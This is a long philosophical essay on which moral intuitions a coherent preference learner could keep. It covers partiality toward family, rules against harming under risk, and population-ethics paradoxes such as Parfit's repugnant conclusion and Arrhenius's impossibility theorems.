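Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of several people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theorists would justify his saving her on the grounds that a man may save his wife in such situations. Williams replied that a husband who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife could reasonably hope that he would save her simply because she was his wife. If Williams is right, a learner that records only a general permission to favour spouses misrepresents what the man values.

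Consequentialists can accept much of this. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* describes their usual reply, which separates what makes an action right from how people should make decisions. Friendship is so valuable that the best outcomes may come from people who don't calculate outcomes when a friend needs them. Critics worry that such a friend would still leave as soon as they could do more good elsewhere, and philosophers still dispute whether the reply succeeds.

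Samuel Scheffler's defence of partiality implies that consistency is a reason to keep it. He argues that part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs do not. Someone who claimed to value their friends but never saw any such reasons would be inconsistent. A learner would therefore find it difficult to keep valuing friendship while rejecting partiality as a mistake. The argument does not establish how strong these reasons are, and Scheffler himself thinks that justice limits them.

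A racist may also see shared race as a reason for loyalty, so anyone defending partiality has to explain why some ties matter and others do not. Niko Kolodny appeals to the history of a relationship. A single act of kindness calls for gratitude, and on his view a long history of mutual care can similarly call for further care. Two strangers of the same race have no such history.

Most compatriots have never met, so loyalty to them is harder to defend on the basis of personal relationships, though they do share laws, taxes and public services. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that duties to compatriots are mainly a way of dividing up duties owed to everyone, as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. An impartial learner could accept this division of labour, but it would also have to help people whose own state had failed them, as a hospital would have to treat a patient whose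 doctor did not turn up.

According to Huemer, natural selection could explain why people believe they have stronger duties to kin and should be loyal to their own society, whether or not these beliefs are true. This might give a learner reason to distrust both beliefs, but it would not make either inconsistent.

### What people expect of relatives and officials

Peter Singer argued that distance does not weaken the duty to help, but when his mother had Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his principles allowed. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) uses this story to introduce five experiments on how people judge such choices. In one scenario, John helps a new neighbour move furniture. The neighbour is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen for years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin have both just moved in and John helps only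 one of them, or he stays at home and plays video games.

The fifth experiment had 388 participants. About half read everyday stories like John's, and the others read about people whose jobs require impartiality, such as a professor with two students who want advice. All participants rated how morally good each person was, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

| What the person did | Everyday: stranger | Everyday: relative | Impartial role: stranger | Impartial role: relative |
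|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only one in need | 6.22 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped this one instead of the other | 4.56 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help the only one in need | 3.81 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In everyday settings where only one person needed help, people gave at least as much credit for helping a stranger as for helping a relative. Helping a stranger earned slightly more credit, but the difference was not statistically significant in these settings. It was significant in the first two experiments and in an analysis that combined all five. When a stranger and a relative both needed help, people clearly preferred the person who helped the relative.

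A learner that recorded only whom John helped would find these ratings inconsistent, since helping the stranger seems better in one comparison and worse in the other. The conflict disappears if it also records whom he neglected. John owes his cousin something he doesn't owe a stranger, so helping the stranger is generous when his cousin doesn't need help, but a breach of duty when she does. Participants' ratings of obligation support this explanation. McManus and colleagues deliberately chose distant relatives, so closer ones would probably produce larger differences.

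A stronger sense of duty may not lead people to do more for their families. *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence* reports that young people gave up most for their families, less for friends and least for strangers, but those with a stronger sense of family obligation did not give their families more.

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) studied what people think of someone who puts strangers first. In four experiments, a total of 2,086 participants read about a woman who chose between helping a relative and doing more good for strangers. In one story, a grandmother could spend a $2,000 prize on repairing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In each experiment, between 63% and 85% of participants thought the woman should help her relative.

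In the first experiment, participants rated women who helped strangers instead as worse potential friends (5.05 against 6.10 out of 7) and worse potential spouses (4.90 against 6.09). They rated them as equally moral and equally good bosses, but as better political leaders (5.13 against 4.53). The lower ratings as friends and spouses appeared in all four experiments, but the higher ratings as leaders appeared only in the first two.

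This distrust did not extend to money, so people seem to doubt an impartial person's loyalty more than their honesty. In the second experiment, participants could send up to 30 cents to a partner, knowing that the experimenter would double it and the partner might return some. They sent an average of 18.6 cents to partners who favoured helping strangers and 18.5 cents to partners who favoured helping family. In the third, participants played a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated with the two kinds of partner almost equally often, at 71% and 72%.

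A learner that pooled such judgements without recording the person's role would learn the wrong preference for each role. Averaging McManus and colleagues' everyday and impartial settings leaves a preference of about 0.2 points for helping the relative, which is too weak for someone acting as a cousin and too strong for someone acting as a professor. Their participants were all Americans, and societies draw the boundary between the two settings differently. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies condemn hiring a relative as corruption, while others would think badly of a man who hired a stranger over his brother.

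## Do rules against doing harm survive?

Rules against harming resemble partiality because they too depend on who is acting. Someone who accepts a rule against killing has a reason not to kill anyone themselves, in addition to any reason to minimize deaths.

Philosophers test these rules on a few standard cases, each of which offers one death in place of five. In the switch case, which goes back to Philippa Foot in 1967, you can turn a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. In the transplant case, a doctor can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Most people would turn the trolley, fewer would push the man, and most think the doctor must not kill.

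One judgement behind this pattern is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A doctor who refuses to operate lets five people die of their illnesses, but a doctor who operates kills a sixth person. This judgement cannot explain why people treat the switch and the footbridge differently, since turning the trolley also kills someone. That difference seems to come from a second judgement, that using a person as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Turning the trolley would work just as well if the side track were empty, while pushing the man works only because his body stops the trolley. Greene attributes the reluctance to push largely to an automatic emotional response.

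As with the runaway mine train, a learner can keep these verdicts only if its descriptions of outcomes include more than the number of deaths. Here they must include who caused each death and how.

### One killing to prevent five

*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people who are each about to murder a different victim. Someone called Protagonist can stop all five murders, but only by killing a sixth innocent person. A rule against killing forbids this. Critics find it paradoxical that a rule that exists because killing is so terrible should lead to five killings instead of one.

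Treating each killing as a very bad outcome does not help, because five killings are still worse than one. Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" (recounted in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). This approach minimises the total number of rights violations, whoever commits them, so it requires Protagonist to kill. Nozick thought that rights instead limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

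The rule even forbids a violation that would prevent more violations by the same person. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives the example of someone who can avoid telling five lies later only by telling one equally wrong lie now. On the view he describes, that person still should not tell the lie now.

A utility function can represent all of this if it is relative to both agent and time. Suppose a gang member knows that he will give in and kill five people next month unless he proves his loyalty by killing one today. Each killing scores −1, and some killings score a further −10.

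| Killings that score a further −10 | He kills one person now | Others kill five people | He kills five people next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| His own, at any time | −11 | −5 | −55 |
| His own, now | −11 | −5 | −5 |

Under the rule, killing one person now must score lowest in its row, which happens only in the last row. This is not contradictory, because the opposing rankings belong to different people. Protagonist prefers five murders by others to one by himself, while a bystander prefers the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* attributes the difference to people's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

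But making the function relative to time can cause the gang member's preferences to reverse. Suppose he foresees in January that he could stop five murders in February by killing one person. In January the February killing carries no extra weight, so he wants his later self to kill (−1 against −5). When February comes, he refuses (−11 against −5). The health ministry's hyperbolic discounting produced the same kind of reversal, and a contractor could charge him in January to commit him to the killing and again in February to release him. He could avoid the reversal by giving his own killings extra weight at all times, but then he should kill one person today to avoid killing five next month. He could also count the January commitment as a wrong in itself, which seems closer to what defenders of the rule believe.

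Adding up people's utility functions eliminates the rule, much as it eliminated the shared permission to favour one's family. If Protagonist scores the single killing at −11 and the five murders at −5, and each of two bystanders scores them at −1 and −5, the totals are −13 and −15. The learner would therefore tell Protagonist to kill, although all three people may agree that nobody should. Here too, the learner would have to learn the principle behind the rule and apply that principle to itself.

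### Whether coherence rules anything out

The method that makes rules against harming coherent works for almost any rule. *Consequentializing* describes the general method, which is to rank the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. For example, a theory that requires people to obey the Ten Commandments becomes a ranking of outcomes in which the agent breaks none of them above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. Critics call such rankings gimmicky. If every rule can be made coherent this way, coherence is no evidence that a rule is worth keeping.

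Brown replies that the test is not completely empty, because some theories fit no ranking. One kind holds that in some situations every available act is wrong, as when a person cannot avoid violating somebody's rights. With a finite number of options, at least one has nothing ranked above it, so no ranking can condemn them all. Another kind changes its verdict on an option when the alternatives change. Brown's example permits any act that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the theory permits the 100-unit option and forbids the 80-unit one. If a 60-unit option replaces the 120-unit one, the theory permits both the 100-unit and 80-unit options. The 80-unit option therefore ranks below the 100-unit one in the first situation and level with it in the second.

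These limits do little to constrain a learner. It could count 80 units as a different outcome when 120 units were available, just as Broome's holidaymaker distinguishes two ways of staying home. The conflict Brown found in the 80% rule would then disappear. Formal coherence therefore gives a learner very little reason either to discard or to keep rules against harming.

Systematic coherence does distinguish between rules, since "Everyone has a special responsibility not to kill" is a general principle, while a ranking assembled one verdict at a time explains nothing. But even a simple principle can give the wrong explanation. Christopher Howard considers a case in which the mafia will kill five people unless someone kills one stranger. He argues that refusing is right because of the value of the stranger, not because of a preference not to be the killer. Defenders of agent-relative rankings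 answer that respect for the victim could justify that preference. The difference matters in new cases, because a learner that has learned only to avoid killing anyone itself may see nothing wrong with persuading somebody else to kill.

### Two small risks

The cases so far stipulate exactly what each act will do. In real life, almost anything a person does could kill someone. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend an absolute ban to acts that might violate it:

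- If the ban covers any chance of a violation, however small, it forbids nearly everything.
- If it applies only when a violation is certain, it forbids almost nothing.
- If it applies above some threshold, such as a 5% chance, it can forbid two acts together while permitting each of them.

Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss the problem with thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to stop them is for a marksman to shoot them dead. He accepts that he ought to kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger.

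Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the rule permits any act with up to a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. The marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784

or 7.84%, so he may not shoot both. There is nothing strange about two acts being safe separately and dangerous together, as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. Here, however, neither shot changes what the other does.

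Thresholds also look arbitrary, since it is hard to see why the limit should be 5% instead of 4% or 6%. Tarsney derives one without choosing a number. He imagines having tickets to a game on a day when he may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping promises is an absolute duty, the best result is to keep a promise and the worst is to break one. Going to the game when he never promised is second best, and painting when he never promised is third. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting has equal chances of the best and third-best results, while the game has equal chances of the second-best and worst. Painting is then at least as likely as the game to turn out at or above any given rank, so he has no good reason to choose the game. Below 50%, the argument doesn't rule out either choice. But Tarsney acknowledges that 50% is far too lenient a limit for a judge who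 might punish an innocent person, and his argument is compatible with stricter rules.

### Ways out

The simplest reply is to give up the absolute ban and discount by probability. If killing an innocent person for certain has a weight of W, a chance p of killing one has a weight of p × W. Suppose W equals the value of saving 100 lives. Each shot then has a weight of 4 lives against the ten it saves, and the two shots together have a weight of 8 against twenty. The answer is the same whether the marksman considers the shots separately or together, because the expected number of killings from both shots is the sum of the expected numbers from each.

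Huemer favours this reply, and for rules about killing, Lazar (2017) also finds decision theory more promising than thresholds. It implies that the marksman should shoot a skier he knows to be innocent if that would save more than 100 people. Tarsney thinks this loses most of what made such rules distinctive. Huemer answers that it is unclear what evidence supports an absolute rule over one that only extreme circumstances can override. Lazar (2016) argues in *Anton's Game* that even the discounted rule may need refinement when someone takes the same risk many times.

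Another reply is to judge whole plans instead of single acts. After shooting one skier, the marksman must spare the other, because a second shot would take his total risk above 5%. Ten people then die who would have lived if he had shot their skier first. Huemer shows that this becomes unworkable for courts. Suppose a court convicts only defendants whose chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, or 1 in 20,000. After 1,026 convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person passes 5%, and it has to stop. If each juror has a separate risk allowance, the proof needed to convict someone depends on which juries the jurors have sat on before. A machine that makes millions of decisions would quickly exhaust any such allowance.

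Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by basing the rule on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, and no individual faces the combined 7.84% risk. This handles the skiers well, but Huemer objects to rules that limit only the risk to each individual. In his case, a soldier can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and killing a million innocent people. Either act would save many times more people than it killed. A 10% limit forbids the shot but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

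Some absolutists would instead forbid only intended harm, following the distinction between means and side effects. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory can't be sure that no civilians will die, but he can be fairly sure that he doesn't intend their deaths. Huemer replies that the problem returns whenever someone intends to harm a particular person who might be innocent, as the marksman does.

Tarsney's own proposal is to judge only single choices and accept what follows. The marksman may shoot both skiers because each choice is permissible, and he may even do it with one bullet, since he is still making two choices. But if his only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to spare both, he faces a single choice with a 7.84% risk and must let twenty people die. Whether he may fire the same bullet at the same two people thus depends on whether he could have shot them separately. Tarsney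 admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but argues that every absolutist has to accept something similar. He starts from one act and changes it step by step:

1. One person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each take such a risk, independently.
3. One person may take all thousand risks over a lifetime.
4. They may take them all at once.
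5. They may do so by pressing a single button.
6. They may press it even if they cannot take the risks separately.
7. They may press it even if it is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people.
8. They may press it even if they know the names of the ten.

The last step permits an act that is certain to kill ten innocent people, to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject one of the steps, and Tarsney thinks the sixth is the least implausible to reject. An absolutist who rejected the seventh would permit an act that is almost certain to kill someone and could kill a thousand, but forbid one that kills exactly ten.

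### What a learner could keep

A weighted aversion to harming survives easily. It can give different finite weights to doing harm and allowing it, and to harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It may also be what most defenders of rules against doing harm want. Aboodi and colleagues say that hardly any secular deontologist today is an absolutist, although Huemer lists several.

A ban that tolerates no risk at all breaks continuity, and giving killing a utility of minus infinity does not solve this. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three cures with a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. All three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest.

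Dropping continuity works better. Each outcome then has a list of scores, and the learner compares deaths first, using lesser harms only to break ties. The doctor now chooses the safest cure. But a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal accident still outweighs any number of headaches, so nobody may drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Smith proposes allowing people to ignore sufficiently tiny risks. But the size of a risk can depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of death, for example, could consist of a thousand different accidents, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Barrington (2022) calls this problem partition sensitivity in *Deontological decision theory*.

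A ban with a threshold can obey all four axioms, but only if the value of the benefits weighed against it levels off. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolute priorities within ordinary expected utility theory. Smith illustrates this kind of approach by scoring the first headache −1, the second −½, the third −¼ and so on, so that the total never reaches −2. If a death scores −2 million, curing any number of headaches can't justify a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, but curing a single headache justifies the drive to the pharmacy, which scores only −0.02. But if ten other people also have headaches, curing one of the eleven is worth less than 0.001, and the drive becomes wrong. To forbid killing one person however many others it would save, a learner would have to let the value of saving lives level off in the same way, which would make it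 almost indifferent to how many people are saved.

Standard training produces a weighted rule against harm rather than an absolute ban, though not by deliberate choice. If raters reject killing an innocent person in every comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit would give that act an infinitely low score, because the formula approaches a probability of 100% without reaching it. In practice, training stops earlier and leaves a finite penalty, whose size depends partly on when it stopped. That penalty could be weaker or stronger than people's own aversion to doing harm, and some language models already favour inaction more than people do.

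## Which intuitions cannot all be kept by any coherent theory?

A coherent learner can keep partiality, a weighted aversion to harming and even near-indifference to numbers if it represents each one suitably. Judgements about large populations are harder to keep. People firmly hold several that contradict each other, so the learner has to give up at least one.

### The mere addition argument

Parfit presented the best-known conflict of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose world A contains 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

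1. Add 1,000 people with a welfare of 10, without affecting anyone else. Their lives are worth living, so the larger world, A+, seems no worse than A. This judgement is the mere addition principle.
2. Compare A+ with world B, where the same number of people all have a welfare of 60. The total rises from 110,000 to 120,000, the average rises from 55 to 60, and the inequality disappears. B seems better than A+. Philosophers call this judgement non-anti-egalitarianism, because rejecting it seems to require thinking that equality is bad.
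3. If B is better than A+ and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A. This step assumes transitivity. It also assumes completeness, because "no worse" has to mean "at least as good".

The argument can then start again from B. Suppose each round doubles the population by adding people at a tenth of the current welfare level, then moves everyone to 60% of the level at the start of the round.

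| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 60 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 21.6 | 172,800 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 4.7 | 299,000 |
| 9 | 512,000 | 1.0 | 516,000 |

By transitivity, a population of 512,000 people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a population of 1,000 people with excellent lives. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He suggested that muzak and potatoes might be the only good things in such lives.

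Most people reject the repugnant conclusion but accept the judgements that lead to it. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, summarises Yew-Kwang Ng's 1989 proof that any plausible ranking must imply the repugnant conclusion, violate mere addition, or violate non-anti-egalitarianism.

Mere addition is the easiest of these judgements to doubt, since it creates a large group who are much worse off than everyone else. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on mere addition. The argument starts with a million people at 100, raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. The original people gain and the new people have lives worth living, so everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer the larger one. Putting all 100 million people at 3 then raises the total from 200 million to 300 million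 and removes the inequality. This final world is better than the original, not just no worse, so this version doesn't need completeness.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Accepting the repugnant conclusion would not remove every conflict. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved this with a theorem that allows some populations to be incomparable and does not assume that the repugnant conclusion is false. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five conditions:

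- **Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
- **Priority:** For some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as slightly improving one other person's life.
- **Non-elitism:** Making one of the best-off people slightly worse off is at least as good as leaving things alone, if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
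- **Non-sadism:** There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
- **Quality:** Whatever population we start with, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The proof constructs populations that the conditions rank in a circle. In the table, 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest welfare levels at which life is worth living.

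| This population | is at least as good as this one | because of |
|---|---|---|
| P: excellent lives and some bad ones | Q: fewer excellent lives, and some lives at 3 | Priority |
| Q | R: a great many lives, all at 3 | Quality and priority |
| R | S: the same number of lives, all at 1 or 2 | Dominance |
| S | T: P's excellent lives and a great many at 1 | Non-elitism |
| T | P | Non-sadism |

Dominance makes R strictly better than S, so transitivity implies that P is better than itself. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.

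The quality condition rules out what he calls the very repugnant conclusion. Suppose one population has 1,000 people in torment, each with welfare of −100, and 300,000 people with welfare of 1, while another has only 1,000 people with welfare of 100. A learner that maximised total welfare would prefer the first population, because its total is 200,000 and the second's is 100,000. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject the very repugnant one, perhaps because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

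### What each theory gives up

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, and Huemer between them examine the main theories of population ethics. Each theory keeps some of these judgements by giving up others.

| Theory | How it ranks populations | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | By total welfare | The repugnant and very repugnant conclusions |
| Average view | By average welfare | Adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many happy ones |
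| Ng's Theory X′ | By average welfare multiplied by a number that levels off as the population grows | The same |
| Sider's principle | Each happy person counts for less than the next happier one | An unequal population can be better than an equal one with more welfare |
| Critical-level view | By total welfare after subtracting a fixed amount per person | Enough lives worth living can be worse than any number of lives in torment |
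| Maximin | By the welfare of the worst-off person | A slight gain for that person outweighs any loss to any number of others |
| Narveson's view | An outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone | Creating ten billion people in agony is no loss if everyone already alive gains slightly |

Even small examples show how these theories conflict with our intuitions. Suppose a world has 1,000 people at welfare level 100, and we must add either 1,000 happy people at 10 or 50 people in torment at −100. Adding the happy people lowers the average to 55, while adding the people in torment lowers it only to about 90. On a critical-level view that subtracts 20 per added person, the happy people contribute −10,000 and the people in torment contribute −6,000. Adding the people in torment is therefore the better option on both the average view and this critical-level view.

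Ng designed Theory X′ as a compromise between the total and average views. Arrhenius considers a version that multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population. The first person adds 1 to the multiplier, the second adds 0.9, the third adds 0.81 and so on. If we start with one person at welfare 100, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so this version ranks adding the person with negative welfare higher.

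Sider's principle avoids this result but favours inequality. If each person counts half as much as the next happier one, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 13 and another at 5 score 13 + 2.5 = 15.5. Theodore Sider devised the principle but, for this reason, does not endorse it.

Theories in which the value of extra people levels off also have the wildlife agency's problem of keeping a running total. Under them, how much reason a couple has to have a child may depend on how many ancient Egyptians lived and how happy they were. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, adds that such views cannot plausibly apply to suffering, because another life of agony is just as bad however many there have already been.

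### From one death to many headaches

A similar conflict arises without changing who exists. Most people think it is better for any number of people to have a mild headache than for one person to die. The philosopher Alastair Norcross challenges this judgement in *Comparing Harms*, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise his argument:

1. Some large number of severe mutilations is worse than one death.
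2. Some larger number of slightly less severe mutilations is worse still.
3. The same holds for each slightly smaller harm, down to sprained ankles and then mild headaches.

By transitivity, some number of headaches is worse than a death. If the chain had nine steps and each needed ten times as many people as the last, a billion headaches would be worse than one death. To reject a step in the chain, one must claim that a harm is worse than any number of the next harm down. Neighbouring harms are so alike that this is hard to believe about any particular pair.

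Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion in two steps in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. He also argues that it is better for them to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have the headache.

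The risk argument seems easier to resist. Someone who drives to a pharmacy for painkillers accepts a small risk for their own benefit, while the one person who dies gets nothing in return. A critic could therefore deny that one certain death is better than five million risks that people would willingly take. This reply does not work against the longer chain, which involves no risk.

### Adding up only comparable claims

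Some philosophers use limited aggregation to try to keep both the judgement that many serious harms can outweigh a death and the judgement that no number of headaches can. On this view, people's claims to help are added up only when they are comparable in strength to the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops a leading version, on which we should satisfy the largest total of the claims that count, with stronger claims weighing more.

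In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) judges whether a claim is strong enough to count against a greater one by imagining the choice facing the person who makes it. A man is permitted to save himself from becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. Headaches do not count against a death at all, because he is not permitted to spare himself a headache instead of saving the stranger.

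Voorhoeve reports an online survey that asked 532 people about both cases. Of these, 63.9% thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% thought neither could, and 4.1% thought both could. Most participants were philosophy students at one university or members of a philosophers' mailing list, so the figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

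The drawback of this view is that its recommendations depend on which options are available. Voorhoeve supposes that the loss of a finger can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death.

| Options | Whom to save |
|---|---|
| One person from death, or 1,000 from paraplegia | The 1,000 |
| 1,000 people from paraplegia, or a billion from losing a finger | The billion |
| One person from death, or a billion from losing a finger | The one |
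| Any one of these groups | The 1,000 |

The choices between pairs form a cycle. A rescuer who plans to save the billion fingers must switch to saving the 1,000 paraplegics on learning that they could save a dying person instead, even though they won't save that person either way. Critics find it absurd to spend effort checking whether an option exists when you already know you won't take it.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too, since a promise can affect what you may do even if you don't keep it. Suppose you have a spare room and decide, permissibly, not to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you remember promising that he could. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker.

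This makes the dependence less strange, but a learner still cannot put the three rescues on one scale. It could score saving the billion fingers lower when that means leaving someone to die, just as Broome's holidaymaker distinguished two ways of staying home. It would then need a separate ranking for each set of options.

Under limited aggregation, adding identical claims to both sides can also change which side should be helped. Suppose ten people with severe impairments just outweigh one person facing death, and a thousand people with mild impairments then join each side. The mild impairments on the dying person's side count because they are weighed against severe impairments, but those on the other side don't because they are weighed against a death. The dying person's side may now outweigh the other. Voorhoeve's 2015 statement of the view excludes such cases by assuming that either all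 or none of the claims on each side count.

### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels keep the judgement about each step and the judgement about the endpoints, and deny that "better than" is transitive. On their view, every population in a sequence can be better than the one before it while the last is worse than the first.

Huemer also offers an argument against this that doesn't rely on the money pump. Suppose four unrelated goods form a cycle, with W better than X, X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than W. W and Y together should be better than X and Z together, since W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But X and Z together should also be better than W and Y together, since X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Each pair is then better than the other. To avoid this result, Temkin and Rachels would have to deny that the values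 of unrelated goods combine in this way.

Arrhenius has an objection that seems more serious for anything that has to act, including a learner. He says the impossibility theorems can be restated as claims about what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is then a situation in which every available option is forbidden.

### Accepting incomparability

Parfit's later solution was to deny that populations always have precise relative values. Two populations can be like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, where neither is better and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make it better than the album. Parfit calls such pairs "imprecisely equally good", and this relation is not transitive.

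Parfit applies this idea to a sequence in which each population is larger than the one before and its people are slightly worse off. If each population is at most imprecisely as good as the one before, the final population can still be worse than the first. He can therefore hold that no number of lives barely worth living is better than many excellent ones, without claiming that the value drops suddenly at some point.

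A harder case for Parfit combines mere addition with small steps. Everyone in a population at welfare level 100 rises to 101, and a million times as many people are added at 95. Parfit accepts that this change is an improvement. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, he must deny that moving everyone to 99 would be a further improvement, although nearly everyone would gain and the original people would lose only two points. In Arrhenius's terms, he gives up non-elitism. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but finds it less implausible than the repugnant conclusion.

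A learner that adopted this solution would need to keep a record of the population it started with. Otherwise, it could take a series of steps, none of which makes things worse, and end up with a population it ranks below the original. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down would prevent this.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer thinks we should give up the intuition that the repugnant conclusion is false, because it conflicts with several firmer intuitions. He argues that every theory that avoids the conclusion has worse implications. He also suspects that people imagine living in each world and ask which they would prefer, which ignores how many people each world contains. Parfit replies that we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be enough, even if we can't picture a very large number. Huemer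 also defends ranking populations by total welfare, which commits him to the very repugnant conclusion as well.

*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory should not be rejected only because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Its 29 signatories are philosophers and economists, including Ng, Broome, Gustafsson and Tarsney, who disagree about the conclusion itself. According to an announcement of the statement, *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*, some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure, and others think it makes no sense. A designer who made avoiding it a fixed requirement would settle a question that these experts want to leave open.

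### What a learner would drop

Suppose a learner asks people to compare each population in the table of nine rounds with the next, and 70% prefer the larger one every time. If it never asks them to compare the first population directly with the last, its data contain no conflict. A Bradley-Terry model fits the answers perfectly and predicts that 99.95% of people would prefer 512,000 lives barely worth living to 1,000 excellent ones, so the learner would reach the repugnant conclusion.

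If it also asks about the first and last populations, and asks every question equally often, the result depends on the size of the majorities.

| Share who prefer the first population to the last | Predicted share who prefer the larger population at each step | Predicted share who prefer the first population to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 68% |
| 60% | 51% | 41% |

If 90% of answers are against the repugnant conclusion, the learner rejects it and reverses all nine judgements that led to it. The learner accepts the conclusion if only 60% are against it, but, as in the charity's survey, asking that question more than twice as often as the others would reverse this result.

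The size of a majority is only one measure of strength, since a small majority may hold its view with great conviction. Huemer describes a common standard in philosophy of making the smallest revision that restores coherence, considering both how many beliefs must change and how strong they are. The learner must still decide how to measure strength, and whether nine similar judgements count as nine beliefs or as one principle applied nine times.

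How a philosopher divides the argument into steps can also affect which intuition a learner gives up. A learner that considers Parfit's original version may drop mere addition, because many people doubt it. Dropping mere addition doesn't block Huemer's version, in which everyone in the original population also gains, so the learner may accept the repugnant conclusion instead.

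## What does reflective equilibrium keep that bare consistency does not settle?

A learner can usually resolve a conflict between judgements in several consistent ways. Reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles, narrows the choice by favouring judgements that a few principles can explain. A judgement that shares a simple principle with many others is more likely to survive than one that doesn't, even if people hold both equally firmly.

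### From Goodman to Rawls

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of logic. People give up a rule if it licenses an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that Rawls had advocated essentially the same method earlier.

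Rawls starts from what he calls considered judgements. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, says these come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Knight imagines someone with far-right convictions who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. Rawls's method would exclude the hesitant judgements that might have changed this person's mind.

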